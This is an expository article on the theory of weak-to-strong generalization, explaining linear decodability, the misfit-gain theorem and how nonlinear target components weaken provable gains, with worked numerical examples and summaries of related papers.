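# Must a concept be linearly decodable in a strong model for weak supervision to yield provable gains?

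## What does it mean for a concept to be linearly decodable, and why do proofs assume it?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine-learning model, trained only on labels from a less capable one, becomes more accurate than that weaker model. Researchers at OpenAI named the effect in 2023 and proposed it as a small-scale version of a problem they expected later, when people would have to supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully check. A weak model, called the supervisor, takes the person's place. Its imperfect labels are the weak labels, and the stronger model that learns from them is the student.

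### The experiment and its score

For each task in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained three models. They fine-tuned (further trained) a small pretrained model on true labels and used it to label new examples. They then trained a large pretrained model on those weak labels alone. They trained another copy of the large model on the true labels and used its accuracy as the ceiling, the best the large model could be expected to do on the task.

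Their score is the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling model 80% and the student 72%, the student has closed 12 points of the 20-point gap, so the recovered gap is 0.6. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it matches the ceiling model, which may be far from perfect.

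On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the share recovered was usually around 10%. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers raised the median recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

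In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat-preference task and reached a score of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, begins by searching the student's internal activations for a truth direction, along which true and false statements separate. However, the agents' method brought no statistically significant improvement in production training of Claude Sonnet 4, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

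Any gain is surprising, because training pushes the student towards the weak labels. With unlimited data, a flexible enough student would copy them perfectly, errors included, and do no better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues suggest that the pretrained student already has good internal representations of the task, so the supervisor only has to elicit them. Proofs of a gain usually formalize this suggestion by restricting the student to simple combinations of features already in its representation, so that it cannot reproduce supervisor errors that do not fit this simple form.

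### A representation small enough to read

A representation is the vector of numbers a model computes internally for an input, usually the activations of one layer. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but this invented example has only two, h₁ and h₂, and covers four equally likely sentences. h₁ is +1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it contains a "not". h₂ is +1 if the sentence's claim, ignoring any "not", is true, and −1 if it is false.

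| Sentence | h₁ | h₂ | True as written? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is in Spain | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Freezing a representation means leaving these numbers unchanged while training a new output layer on top of them. If the new layer is linear, it is called a linear probe, and it gives each coordinate a fixed weight and outputs a·h₁ + b·h₂. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced such probes as measuring instruments, comparing them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The student's linear span, S, is the set of all functions a probe could produce with any choice of a and b. A concept is linearly decodable when it equals, or nearly equals, some function in S.

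"The claim without the 'not' is true" is linearly decodable here because it equals h₂ (take a = 0 and b = 1). "The sentence is true as written" equals the product h₁·h₂, which no linear function can match, because the first row requires a + b = 1 and the last row requires −a − b = 1. Adding a constant term still doesn't make a match possible. If the model's next layer computes the product and stores it as a third coordinate, truth as written becomes linearly decodable, even though the new layer contains no information that the old one lacked.

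### Computed, present, decodable

The toy example separates three claims that people easily confuse. The first is that the whole network can compute the concept, using all its layers and perhaps many steps of written reasoning. The second is that the concept is present in the activations, so that some function of them, however complicated, yields the answer. The third, linear decodability, is more demanding because it requires that a weighted sum of the activations be enough. In the example, truth as written is present at the two-coordinate layer, and a model with a multiplying layer further up can compute it, but no linear probe on the two-coordinate layer can read it out.

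Data can contain information that a limited decoder cannot extract. An encrypted message, for example, contains the sender's plans in full, in the sense of classical information theory, since unlimited computation would recover them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure of information relative to a limited decoder. If the decoder is a linear regression, their measure reduces (up to scale) to R², the share of a quantity's variation that the regression explains, so linear decodability is a matter of degree.

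Alain and Bengio had seen the same thing layer by layer. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the error of probes predicting the object in the picture fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, even though later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than the pixels do.

Whether a concept is linearly decodable also depends on how the experimenter defines it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes for "my stone" against "your stone", where "my" refers to the player about to move, reached 99%. A stone's colour follows from whose stone it is and whose turn it is, so colour is a product of two simpler facts, much like truth as written in the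 table. The survey concludes that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset.

A good probe score also does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. It adds that a low score may mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple. A concept can even be decodable from a network that has not yet learned to do the task. When Alain and Bengio probed a network for handwritten digits before any training, the random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

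The proofs assume that the specific concept being learned is close to a weighted sum of the specific student's features. Hope for weak-to-strong generalization usually rests on the student's abilities instead. Burns and colleagues reason that if a model can write complicated code, it should also have a good representation of whether the code follows the user's instructions. That seems plausible, but it does not establish that the concept is close to a weighted sum of the model's features.

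### Functions as vectors

The proofs measure error by squared distance. For two functions f and g of the input,

d(f, g) = average over inputs of (f(x) − g(x))²

where the average weights each input by how often it occurs. The supervisor's error is its squared distance from the truth, the student's error likewise, and the gain is the first minus the second. This is a regression measure. Most of the language experiments score yes/no answers instead, so the theory idealizes them somewhat.

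With this distance, functions can be treated as vectors in ordinary geometry. A function's values on the four sentences are the entries of its vector, so h₁ is (1, −1, 1, −1), h₂ is (1, 1, −1, −1), and truth as written, T, is (1, −1, −1, 1). The squared length of a function is the average of its squared values, which is 1 for all three. Two functions are perpendicular when the average of their product is zero, as it is for every pair among h₁, h₂ and T.

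S is then the plane spanned by h₁ and h₂. With plentiful weak labels, a linear student that minimizes squared error learns the point in S nearest to those labels, which is their projection onto S. Suppose the target is h₂ and the supervisor's labels are h₂ + 0.5·h₁ + 0.5·T, which are wrong by 1 on both sentences about France and right on both about Spain. The supervisor's error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Projection removes the T part, which is perpendicular to S, and keeps the rest. The student learns h₂ + 0.5·h₁, with an error of 0.25. It halves the supervisor's error using only the supervisor's labels, because it cannot reproduce the T part.

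### Why theorists choose linear students

Proofs assume linear decodability mainly for its geometry. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used that geometry to relate the gain to the misfit, the trained student's remaining error on the weak labels. Their argument assumes that the target lies in the set of functions the student can learn (realizability) and that this set is convex, meaning that any blend of two members is also a member. Linear functions are the standard example, but the argument doesn't require linearity. Full linearity has a further consequence when a student learns from several supervisors at once. Li and Cai (2026) point out in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that training a linear student on a mixture of labels gives the same result as mixing separately trained students. Re-tuning the training settings for each mixture,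 or fine-tuning the network nonlinearly, breaks that equality.

Assuming linearity also has a practical defence, because training only the last layer of a pretrained network is common, takes little compute, and makes the student a linear function on a frozen representation. Charikar and colleagues rely on this, as do Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Xue and colleagues also found that a measure they derived for linear students predicted trends when they fine-tuned entire language models.

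The most ambitious defence covers fine-tuning of the whole network. If training moves the weights only slightly, from θ₀ to θ, then the output on an input x is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here the gradient, ∇f(x; θ₀), measures how sensitive the output on x is to a small change in each weight. The change in output from training is therefore linear in the gradient, which serves as a frozen representation. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this to extend its linear analysis to general fine-tuning.

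*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested whether fine-tuning stays close to a linear approximation on 14 language tasks, using RoBERTa-base, which is small by current standards, and mostly 16 or 64 training examples per class. To pass, the linear approximation had to recover at least half of fine-tuning's gain, and the gradients had to stay nearly fixed during training. Eight tasks passed consistently, all with a prompt that recast the task as filling in a missing word. Xue and colleagues cite this work for the claim that fine-tuning of large language models "largely operates" in the linear regime, which seems to me too strong a reading of eight tasks in fourteen on one small model. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) proves that penalizing movement away from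 the pretrained weights keeps training close to the linear approximation. The paper also acknowledges that the approximation sometimes fails without such a penalty, and that too heavy a penalty can hurt performance.

Even where the approximation holds, "linear" now means linear in the model's gradient with respect to its weights. The gradient for the last layer's weights is that layer's activation vector, so the full gradient contains the ordinary activations as well as the gradients for the other layers. An ordinary probe can therefore miss a concept that is linear in the full gradient and so available to fine-tuning with small updates. But small updates allow little feature learning (change in the representation itself), so Dong and colleagues conclude that the pretrained features must already be expressive enough for the task.

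### Two ways to be disappointed

The target may not be fully linear in the representation. If the truth is h₂ + 0.5·T, a linear student learns only h₂, even from perfect labels. It misses the nonlinear remainder, 0.5·T, whose mean square, written ε, is 0.25 here. No linear student on this representation can get below that error, whoever supplies the labels. OpenAI's probe measurements suggest that most of its language tasks had some such remainder in the student's final layer.

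The supervisor's errors may instead lie in the plane. If the truth is h₂ and the labels are h₂ + 0.7·h₁, the target is perfectly decodable, but the gain is zero because the student reproduces the labels exactly. In Li and Cai's general result, the student reproduces all of the error inside S and filters out only the part perpendicular to S.

We can't tell from weak labels alone whether the filtering helped, because projection discards both truth and error outside S. Li and Cai construct two cases with the same inputs, weak labels and trained students. In one, the component that a student discards is part of the truth, and the student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's. In the other, the discarded component is mostly supervisor error, and the student's squared error is 3 lower.

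## How does a linearly decodable target guarantee a gain?

In the France and Spain example, the student dropped a component of the weak labels with a mean square of 0.25, and its error was exactly 0.25 lower than its supervisor's. These two quantities are equal whenever a linear student learns a linearly decodable target. This follows from a theorem by Charikar and colleagues, in which the misfit (here, the mean square of the dropped component) is a lower bound on the gain.

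### The misfit theorem

Let f be the target, g the weak labels and s the student after training, each of them a function of the input. Let V be the set of all functions the student can learn. For a linear student on a frozen representation, V is the linear span S. The theorem has three conditions:

- V is convex.
- The student is the function in V with the smallest squared distance to the weak labels, averaged over all inputs and not just over a sample.
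- The target f is in V (realizability).

Under these conditions,

d(s, f) ≤ d(g, f) − d(s, g)

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. When V is S, the third condition means that the target is exactly linearly decodable.

The misfit, d(s, g), compares the student's outputs with the weak labels, so an experimenter can measure it without true labels. If the conditions hold, the gain is guaranteed to be at least as large as the measured misfit.

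### The proof

The proof compares the supervisor with the truth by way of the student. On every input, f − g = (f − s) + (s − g). Squaring both sides and averaging over inputs gives

d(g, f) = d(s, f) + d(s, g) + 2c

where c is the average of (f − s)·(s − g). If c is zero or positive, the theorem follows at once, so all the work lies in showing that c can't be negative.

Take a small step from the trained student towards the truth, covering a fraction t of the distance, to the function w = s + t(f − s). This is the step that uses realizability. Because f is in V and V is convex, w is in V too, which means that the student could have learned w. It learned s instead, so w can't be closer to the weak labels than s is:

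d(w, g) ≥ d(s, g)

Expanding the left side gives d(s, g) + 2tc + t²·d(s, f). After subtracting d(s, g) from both sides and dividing by t, what remains is

2c + t·d(s, f) ≥ 0

This holds for every t between 0 and 1, however small. The second term vanishes as t shrinks, so c is at least zero.

If f were outside V, then w could be outside V too. We could then infer nothing about w from the fact that training ended at s, so c could be negative, and the gain could be smaller than the misfit or even below zero.

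For a linear span the inequality becomes an equality. S also contains the functions reached by stepping from s directly away from the truth, and the same argument applied to those steps shows that c can't be positive either. So c is zero, and the gain equals the misfit. Li and Cai write the gain as the mean square of the part of the supervisor's error that lies outside S. The two versions agree because the target lies inside S, so whatever the student drops from the weak labels must be error.

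The gain can exceed the misfit when the student is limited to a convex set with edges. Suppose the student has a single feature, x = ±1, and its weight must stay between −1 and 1. If the target is 0.5x and the supervisor outputs 2x, the student learns x. The supervisor's error is 2.25 and the student's is 0.25, so the gain is 2, which is twice the misfit of 1.

### Two bits

The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student's representation contains the constant 1, x₁ and x₂, but not the product x₁x₂. The target is x₁, which is linearly decodable, and the supervisor outputs

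g = x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.6x₁x₂

The student's three features are perpendicular and each has mean square 1, so the best weight for a feature is the average of that feature times the weak label. These averages are 0 for the constant, 1 for x₁ and 0.3 for x₂, so the student learns x₁ + 0.3x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | Target | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
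| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.7 | −1.3 |

The supervisor's error is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45. The student's error is 0.3² = 0.09, and the misfit is 0.6² = 0.36. As the theorem requires, 0.09 = 0.45 − 0.36.

The gain is an average, so it need not appear on every input. When x₁ = −1, the student and its supervisor are both 0.3 from the truth. All of the improvement comes from the two inputs with x₁ = +1, where the distance falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Accuracy doesn't improve, because the supervisor already gets all four answers right if a positive output counts as "yes" and a negative one as "no".

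### A guarantee relative to the supervisor

The theorem guarantees that the student does at least as well as the supervisor, whatever rule the supervisor's labels follow. Charikar and colleagues remark that under realizability any misfit is "in the correct direction".

A student can outperform a poor supervisor and still perform badly. With the same student and target, a supervisor that outputs −x₁ + x₁x₂ has an error of 5. The student learns −x₁, which has an error of 4. The gain is 1, equal to the misfit, but the student is wrong on every input. The gain can also be zero, since the misfit is zero whenever the weak labels are in V.

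A large misfit does not guarantee a gain by itself, because the bound applies only to a student that fits the weak labels as closely as V allows. In the two-bit example, an untrained student that outputs 0 everywhere has a misfit of 1.45, but its error is 1, more than double the supervisor's.

Real students also train on finite samples. A second theorem in the same paper adds error terms to the bound to account for this and for targets that are only nearly in V.

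### Gain and misfit in experiments

Charikar and colleagues first tested the prediction on synthetic tasks that satisfied realizability by construction. They used a random five-layer network as the true representation, generated 100 new tasks as linear functions of it, and gave the student that representation. The supervisors used a poorer one, which a two-layer network had learned from other tasks. Across the tasks, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. The pattern persisted when the student learned its own representation.

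It also held when the task was to predict properties of real molecules. The theorem's upper bound on the student's error is the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which suggests choosing the supervisor with the smallest bound. On Lipop, a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fats, this rule picked the best of eight students, with an error of 1.07 against 1.12 to 1.24 for the others. On FreeSolv, another of the datasets, it picked a student with an error of 5.00 when the best had 3.84.

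On a third dataset, ESOL, the rule again found the best student, but the upper bound on that student's error was −0.89. A squared error can't be negative, so the exact theorem's conditions can't all have held. The paper attributes negative bounds to the extra error terms from finite samples and targets outside V. Evidently the rule can still rank students usefully when its guarantee doesn't hold.

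In another test, the researchers swapped the roles, so that an eight-layer network supervised a two-layer student. The student did worse than its supervisor, by an amount that matched the misfit. The supervisor's labels were close to the truth, and most of what the student failed to reproduce from them was correct.

### From squared error to cross-entropy

On tasks with yes/no answers, models usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to this case. If the true probability of "yes" is p and a model outputs q, the cross-entropy is

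−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q)

Subtracting the lowest value this can take, which depends only on p, leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

KL divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. It equals cross-entropy minus the target's entropy, which is the same for student and supervisor, so the student's gain over the supervisor is the same in either measure.

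KL divergence and squared distance both belong to a family of error measures known as Bregman divergences. Each member of the family comes from a strictly convex (bowl-shaped) function ψ, through the formula

D(a, b) = ψ(a) − ψ(b) − ψ′(b)·(a − b)

This is the height of the curve ψ at a above the line that touches the curve at b. With ψ(a) = a², the formula gives (a − b)². With ψ(a) = a·log a + (1 − a)·log(1 − a), it gives KL(a‖b). The projection argument works for the whole family: stepping from the student towards a target in V still can't bring it closer to the weak labels. For cross-entropy the result, averaged over inputs, is

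KL(f‖s) ≤ KL(f‖g) − KL(s‖g)

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters. The theorem applies only if the student minimizes the misfit term KL(s‖g), in which the student's output comes first. Ordinary training instead minimizes KL(g‖s), with the supervisor's label first.

In an invented example, two equally likely questions each have a true "yes" probability of 0.9. The supervisor outputs 0.5 for one and 0.9 for the other. The student must give both the same probability, so the target is realizable.

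| Training | Student's output | Gain | Misfit, KL(s‖g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed, minimizing KL(s‖g) | 0.75 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Ordinary, minimizing KL(g‖s) | 0.70 | 0.068 | 0.118 |

Ordinary training still produces a gain here, but the gain is smaller than the misfit. The bound also fails if we measure the misfit in the ordinary direction, because the misfit is then 0.102, still more than the gain. The extension therefore covers cross-entropy as a measure of error, but not the usual way of training on it.

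Mulgund and Pabbaraju require realizability in both their general theorem and its cross-entropy version. Convexity is also a condition, and a single linear probe that outputs probabilities doesn't meet it. In the cross-entropy version, they get around this by training a weighted average of k such probes, which adds an error term that shrinks like 1/√k.

The condition also mattered in their experiments. When GPT-2 supervised larger models in its family on four language datasets, every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, and larger misfits went with lower losses. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, the opposite of what the theorem guarantees. Even students trained on true labels kept a substantial loss, so the targets were not realizable. When the researchers replaced the true labels with the predictions of the best student trained on them, gain and misfit came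 much closer together. This makes the target realizable by definition, but the gain then measures progress towards that student's predictions rather than towards the true labels.

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), gives a bound for classification that doesn't need realizability. The student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the misfit, where the misfit takes the supervisor's output as its first argument. This bound applies in both directions, so a student that disagrees with its supervisor may be better or worse by up to that amount. Realizability allows the misfit theorem to rule out a worse student.

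## What breaks when the target is encoded nonlinearly?

If the target is not realizable by a linear student, the student can discard part of the target along with the supervisor's errors when it fits the weak labels. For squared error, an exact formula gives the balance between the two.

### The exact gain

The weak labels are g = f + e, where f is the target and e is the supervisor's error. Each of these splits into a part inside the student's linear span S and a part perpendicular to it:

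f = Pf + Qf  and  e = Pe + Qe

Pf is the point in S nearest to f, and Qf is the nonlinear remainder. Pe and Qe are the corresponding parts of the error e. ‖h‖² denotes the mean square of a function h, so ε = ‖Qf‖².

The student learns the projection of the labels, Pf + Pe. Subtracting the target leaves Pe − Qf, whose two pieces are perpendicular, so their mean squares add:

student's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qf‖²

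The supervisor's error splits in the same way:

supervisor's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

In the difference, ‖Pe‖² cancels:

gain = ‖Qe‖² − ‖Qf‖²

Li and Cai prove this more generally, for a student that learns from a weighted mixture of any number of supervisors, with weights that sum to one. In that case e is the weighted sum of the supervisors' errors. When Qf is zero, the formula reduces to the misfit theorem for linear students.

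When Qf isn't zero, the misfit no longer equals the gain in general. The student drops Qf + Qe from the labels, which mixes truth with error, and the same algebra gives

gain = misfit − 2 × average of Qf·(Qf + Qe)

The cross term c in the proof of the misfit theorem is the negative of this average. If the supervisor has learned some of the nonlinear part of the truth, the average is usually positive, so the misfit overstates the gain. That would explain why Mulgund and Pabbaraju consistently found misfits larger than gains. They measured KL divergence, for which this formula isn't exact, but the discrepancy is in the direction it predicts.

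With a perfect supervisor, e is zero, so the misfit is ε and the gain is −ε. Charikar and colleagues came close to this case when they swapped the roles of their large and small networks.

### A good supervisor and a useless student

In the two-bit example, the student's representation contains the constant 1, x₁ and x₂. Suppose the target is now x₁x₂, which is +1 when the bits agree and −1 when they differ. This is exclusive-or, up to sign, and truth in the France and Spain table has the same form. The supervisor outputs 0.8x₁x₂, which has the right sign on every input and differs from the target by exactly 0.2, so its squared error is 0.04.

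O'Donnell and Tan (2012) prove in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* that different products of independent, fair ±1 bits are perpendicular. The supervisor's labels are therefore perpendicular to all three of the student's features, so the best weight for each feature is zero. The student outputs 0 everywhere and has an error of 1, compared with the supervisor's 0.04, so the gain is 0.04 − 1 = −0.96.

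The misfit is 0.64. Applying the misfit theorem without checking realizability would give an upper bound of 0.04 − 0.64 = −0.60 on the student's error, but a squared error can't be negative.

Better labels would not help, because a linear model cannot fit exclusive-or even when every label is correct. *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, a programming exercise, codes the bits and the correct answers as 0 and 1. The least-squares linear fit then has zero weights and outputs 0.5 for every input.

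Although x₁ and x₂ together determine the target, the student does exactly as badly as one whose representation contains only the constant.

If x₁x₂ is added to the representation as a fourth coordinate, the student learns 0.8x₁x₂ and its error falls from 1 to 0.04, which only matches its supervisor's error. The coordinates 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ span every function of two bits, so this student would copy any supervisor exactly and never improve on it.

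Adding a coordinate enlarges S, which can shrink both Qf and Qe. If the new coordinate has mean square 1 and is perpendicular to the existing ones, the student's error falls by the square of the target's coefficient on it and rises by the square of the supervisor error's coefficient. Here, the student's error falls by 1 and rises by 0.04. The student would get worse if the supervisor error's coefficient were larger in absolute value than the target's.

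The size of the remainder also depends on how often each kind of input occurs. In the France and Spain example, suppose that 90% of sentences are affirmative, whether or not the underlying claim is true. Truth as written, h₁h₂, then agrees with h₂ on 90% of sentences. The best linear fit is 0.8h₂, and ε is only 0.36 instead of 1. The average error is lower even though the student has the wrong sign on every negated sentence, and these sentences account for nine-tenths of the error.

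### A gain without linear decodability

Now let the target be x₁ + 0.3x₁x₂, and let the supervisor output x₁ − x₁x₂. The representation is again 1, x₁ and x₂, so the target isn't linearly decodable. The student learns x₁.

| x₁ | x₂ | Target | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.3 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1.3 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.7 | −2 | −1 |

The supervisor is 1.3 from the truth on every input and the student is 0.3 from it, so the squared error falls from 1.69 to 0.09. This gain of 1.6 is larger than the misfit of 1 because the supervisor has the nonlinear part of the target with the wrong sign, and the student drops that part.

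So linear decodability isn't necessary for a gain. The condition that replaces it is

‖Qe‖² > ‖Qf‖²

The student improves on its supervisor only if, outside the student's span, the supervisor's error has a larger mean square than the target does. If the target is linearly decodable, its mean square outside the span is zero. Otherwise, the student can be worse than its supervisor, though never by more than ε.

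The supervisor's overall accuracy usually doesn't determine whether the condition holds. In an example by Li and Cai, ε is 2 and the weak labels have an average squared error of 5, of which 4 lies along one direction and 1 along another. The student's average error is 2 + 1 = 3 if the larger part is outside S, because the student filters that part out, and 2 + 4 = 6 if the larger part is inside S, because the student copies it. Overall accuracy is enough only when the supervisor's error is below ε, because the student is then certain to be worse.

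### The floor

Perfect labels remove ‖Pe‖² from the student's error but leave the nonlinear remainder ε, which is the lowest error the representation allows a linear student. Li and Cai show that ‖Pe‖², the error caused by the weak labels, is exactly how much the student's error exceeds that of a linear student trained on true labels.

Two students can have the same error for different reasons. In the original two-bit example, where the target was x₁, the student's error of 0.09 came entirely from the labels, so correct labels would have removed it. The student in the table above also has an error of 0.09, but all of it comes from the floor ε. Correct labels would leave this student unchanged, and only a representation that includes x₁x₂ would help. An experimenter with enough true labels can distinguish the two cases by training a second linear student on those labels, since that student's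 error estimates ε.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) metric can hide the error floor, because it compares the student with a ceiling model trained on true labels. If the ceiling model is linear on the same frozen representation, the floor applies to it too. The student in the table matches this ceiling, so its PGR is 1 even though its error is still 0.09.

The exclusive-or student also scores 1. If performance is the negative of the squared error, that student and its ceiling model both perform 0.96 worse than the supervisor, and dividing −0.96 by −0.96 gives 1. The score has its usual meaning only when the ceiling model outperforms the supervisor.

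These formulas describe a student that minimizes squared error without any penalty. Li and Cai also consider a learner that outputs half of whatever label it sees, as a heavy penalty on large weights might cause. If the true value is 1, training on correct labels gives an output of 0.5 and an error of 0.25. Training on a supervisor that outputs 2 gives an output of 1 and no error, because the halving cancels the supervisor's doubling. No student whose output stays in S can have an error below ε, which is zero here, but training on correct labels doesn't always give the lowest possible error.

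### Accuracy instead of squared error

A yes/no answer only needs the right sign. The majority vote of three ±1 bits shows how much difference this makes. O'Donnell and Tan write it as

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃

For a student whose features are the constant and the three bits, the last term is a nonlinear remainder with ε = 0.25. The linear part still has the same sign as the majority on all eight inputs, so a student trained on true labels would classify every input correctly even though its squared error cannot fall below 0.25.

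A student can be more accurate than its supervisor but have a higher squared error. Suppose the supervisor is exactly right on seven of the eight inputs but outputs −0.1 instead of 1 when all three bits are +1. The student learns 0.3625(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 0.1375, which has the correct sign on every input. Accuracy rises from 87.5% to 100%, but squared error also rises, from 0.15 to 0.33.

A linear student also fails on exclusive-or when judged by accuracy. No linear function has the right sign on all four inputs, and the best are right on three. The least-squares student outputs 0 on every input, so it predicts neither label.

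The opposite reversal can be severe. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) proves that minimizing a convex loss such as squared error can produce a linear classifier that is wrong on nearly every example, even when another linear classifier is right on nearly all of them. The construction uses a single feature, x. For instance, suppose 90% of examples lie at x = ±0.1, where the correct answer is the sign of x, and 10% lie at x = ±1, where the correct answer is the opposite sign. Answering with the sign of x is right 90% of the time. But the distant examples dominate the least-squares fit, which gives x a weight of about −0.09 and is therefore right only 10% of the time.

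These results come from training on true labels. Suppose instead that a supervisor always has the right sign but outputs ±3 where the target is ±1. The student's squared error is about 1, a large improvement on the supervisor's 4, but its accuracy is only 10%, compared with the supervisor's 100%.

When the set of available classifiers is rich enough, the one with the lowest squared error on the true labels also makes the fewest mistakes, so squared error is a sound substitute for accuracy. Ben-David and colleagues point out that for linear classifiers this reasoning requires the best possible predictor to be linear. If part of the target is nonlinear, the linear classifier with the lowest squared error may not be the most accurate one, even when the labels are perfect. The loss of accuracy is smaller if most examples lie far from the boundary between "yes" and "no", but the worst case is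 more severe for squared losses than for the hinge loss, which grows only in proportion to how far an answer falls short of a required margin.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju likewise note that their guarantee for cross-entropy doesn't extend to accuracy, even with a realizable target. In their experiments, the two measures mostly moved together. As the students got larger and the loss fell, accuracy never fell on three of the four language datasets, and it rose on both image datasets.

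## How close to linear is close enough?

A trained representation is unlikely to make any target exactly linear, so a useful guarantee has to allow for a small nonlinear remainder. It also has to use quantities an experimenter can measure. The exact gain, ‖Qe‖² − ε, doesn't meet this requirement because both terms depend on the ground truth.

### The √ε term

A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues relaxes two conditions of the misfit theorem. The target may lie outside V, the set of functions the student can learn, at a squared distance ε from the nearest function in V. The student also trains on n weakly labelled examples instead of the whole input distribution. V must still be convex, and all the functions must be bounded. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples,

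student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼)

C measures the complexity of V, and O(·) hides constant factors. The last two terms vanish as n grows, but the √ε term remains however many weak labels the student is trained on.

For small ε, √ε is much larger than ε. If the target has mean square 1 and the best linear function misses 1% of it, ε is 0.01 but √ε is 0.1. The root appears because the triangle inequality applies to root-mean-square distances, not to their squares. The proof replaces the target with the nearest function in V, which changes a root-mean-square distance r by up to √ε, and squaring r + √ε produces a cross term 2r√ε. The fourth roots appear because sampling error in the misfit shrinks like 1/√n and the proof then takes another square root. Halving those terms therefore requires 16 times as many weak labels.

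With unlimited data, the steps of the proof give explicit constants:

gain ≥ misfit − 2ε − 2√(ε·W) − 2√(ε·A)

W is the supervisor's error, and A is the squared distance between the trained student and the function in V nearest the target.

Yao and colleagues derive a similar bound for KL divergence. They treat a model's outputs over all inputs as one probability distribution, and the student minimizes the reversed divergence. Their proof also adds a term of order √ε, where ε is now a divergence, while the sampling terms shrink like 1/√n. The constant on √ε is inversely proportional to the smallest output the models may produce, so the guarantee is weak when some outputs are close to zero. If the student minimizes the divergence in the usual direction, the result needs a further assumption about how the truth compares with both models' outputs, which nobody can check without knowing the truth.

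Some error terms in this literature cover other departures from the ideal. Mulgund and Pabbaraju allow the student's misfit to be slightly above the minimum, including on questions with more than two answers, but still assume that the target is realizable. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) does not rely on projection onto a convex set. Its bound guarantees a gain roughly equal to the expected misfit if a residual term is small enough. Reducing the expected misfit is one way to shrink the residual, but it also shrinks the guaranteed gain.

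### The 4ε rule

For a linear student and squared error, a sharper bound follows from the identity

gain = misfit − 2 × average of Qf·Qg

Here Qf is the nonlinear remainder of the target, and Qg is the part of the weak labels that the student drops. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average product of two functions is at most the product of their root mean squares, in absolute value. The root mean square of Qf is √ε, and that of Qg is √misfit. So

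misfit − 2√(ε × misfit) ≤ gain ≤ misfit + 2√(ε × misfit)

The lower end is positive exactly when √misfit is greater than 2√ε. A gain is therefore certain if

misfit > 4ε

This table gives the smallest gain consistent with each pair of values.

| ε | Misfit 0.04 | Misfit 0.16 | Misfit 0.36 | Misfit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
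| 0.09 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0 |

The share of the misfit that is guaranteed to be gain depends only on the ratio of ε to the misfit. If ε is 1% of the misfit, at least 80% of the misfit is gain. At 4%, the guaranteed share is 60%, and at 25% it is zero.

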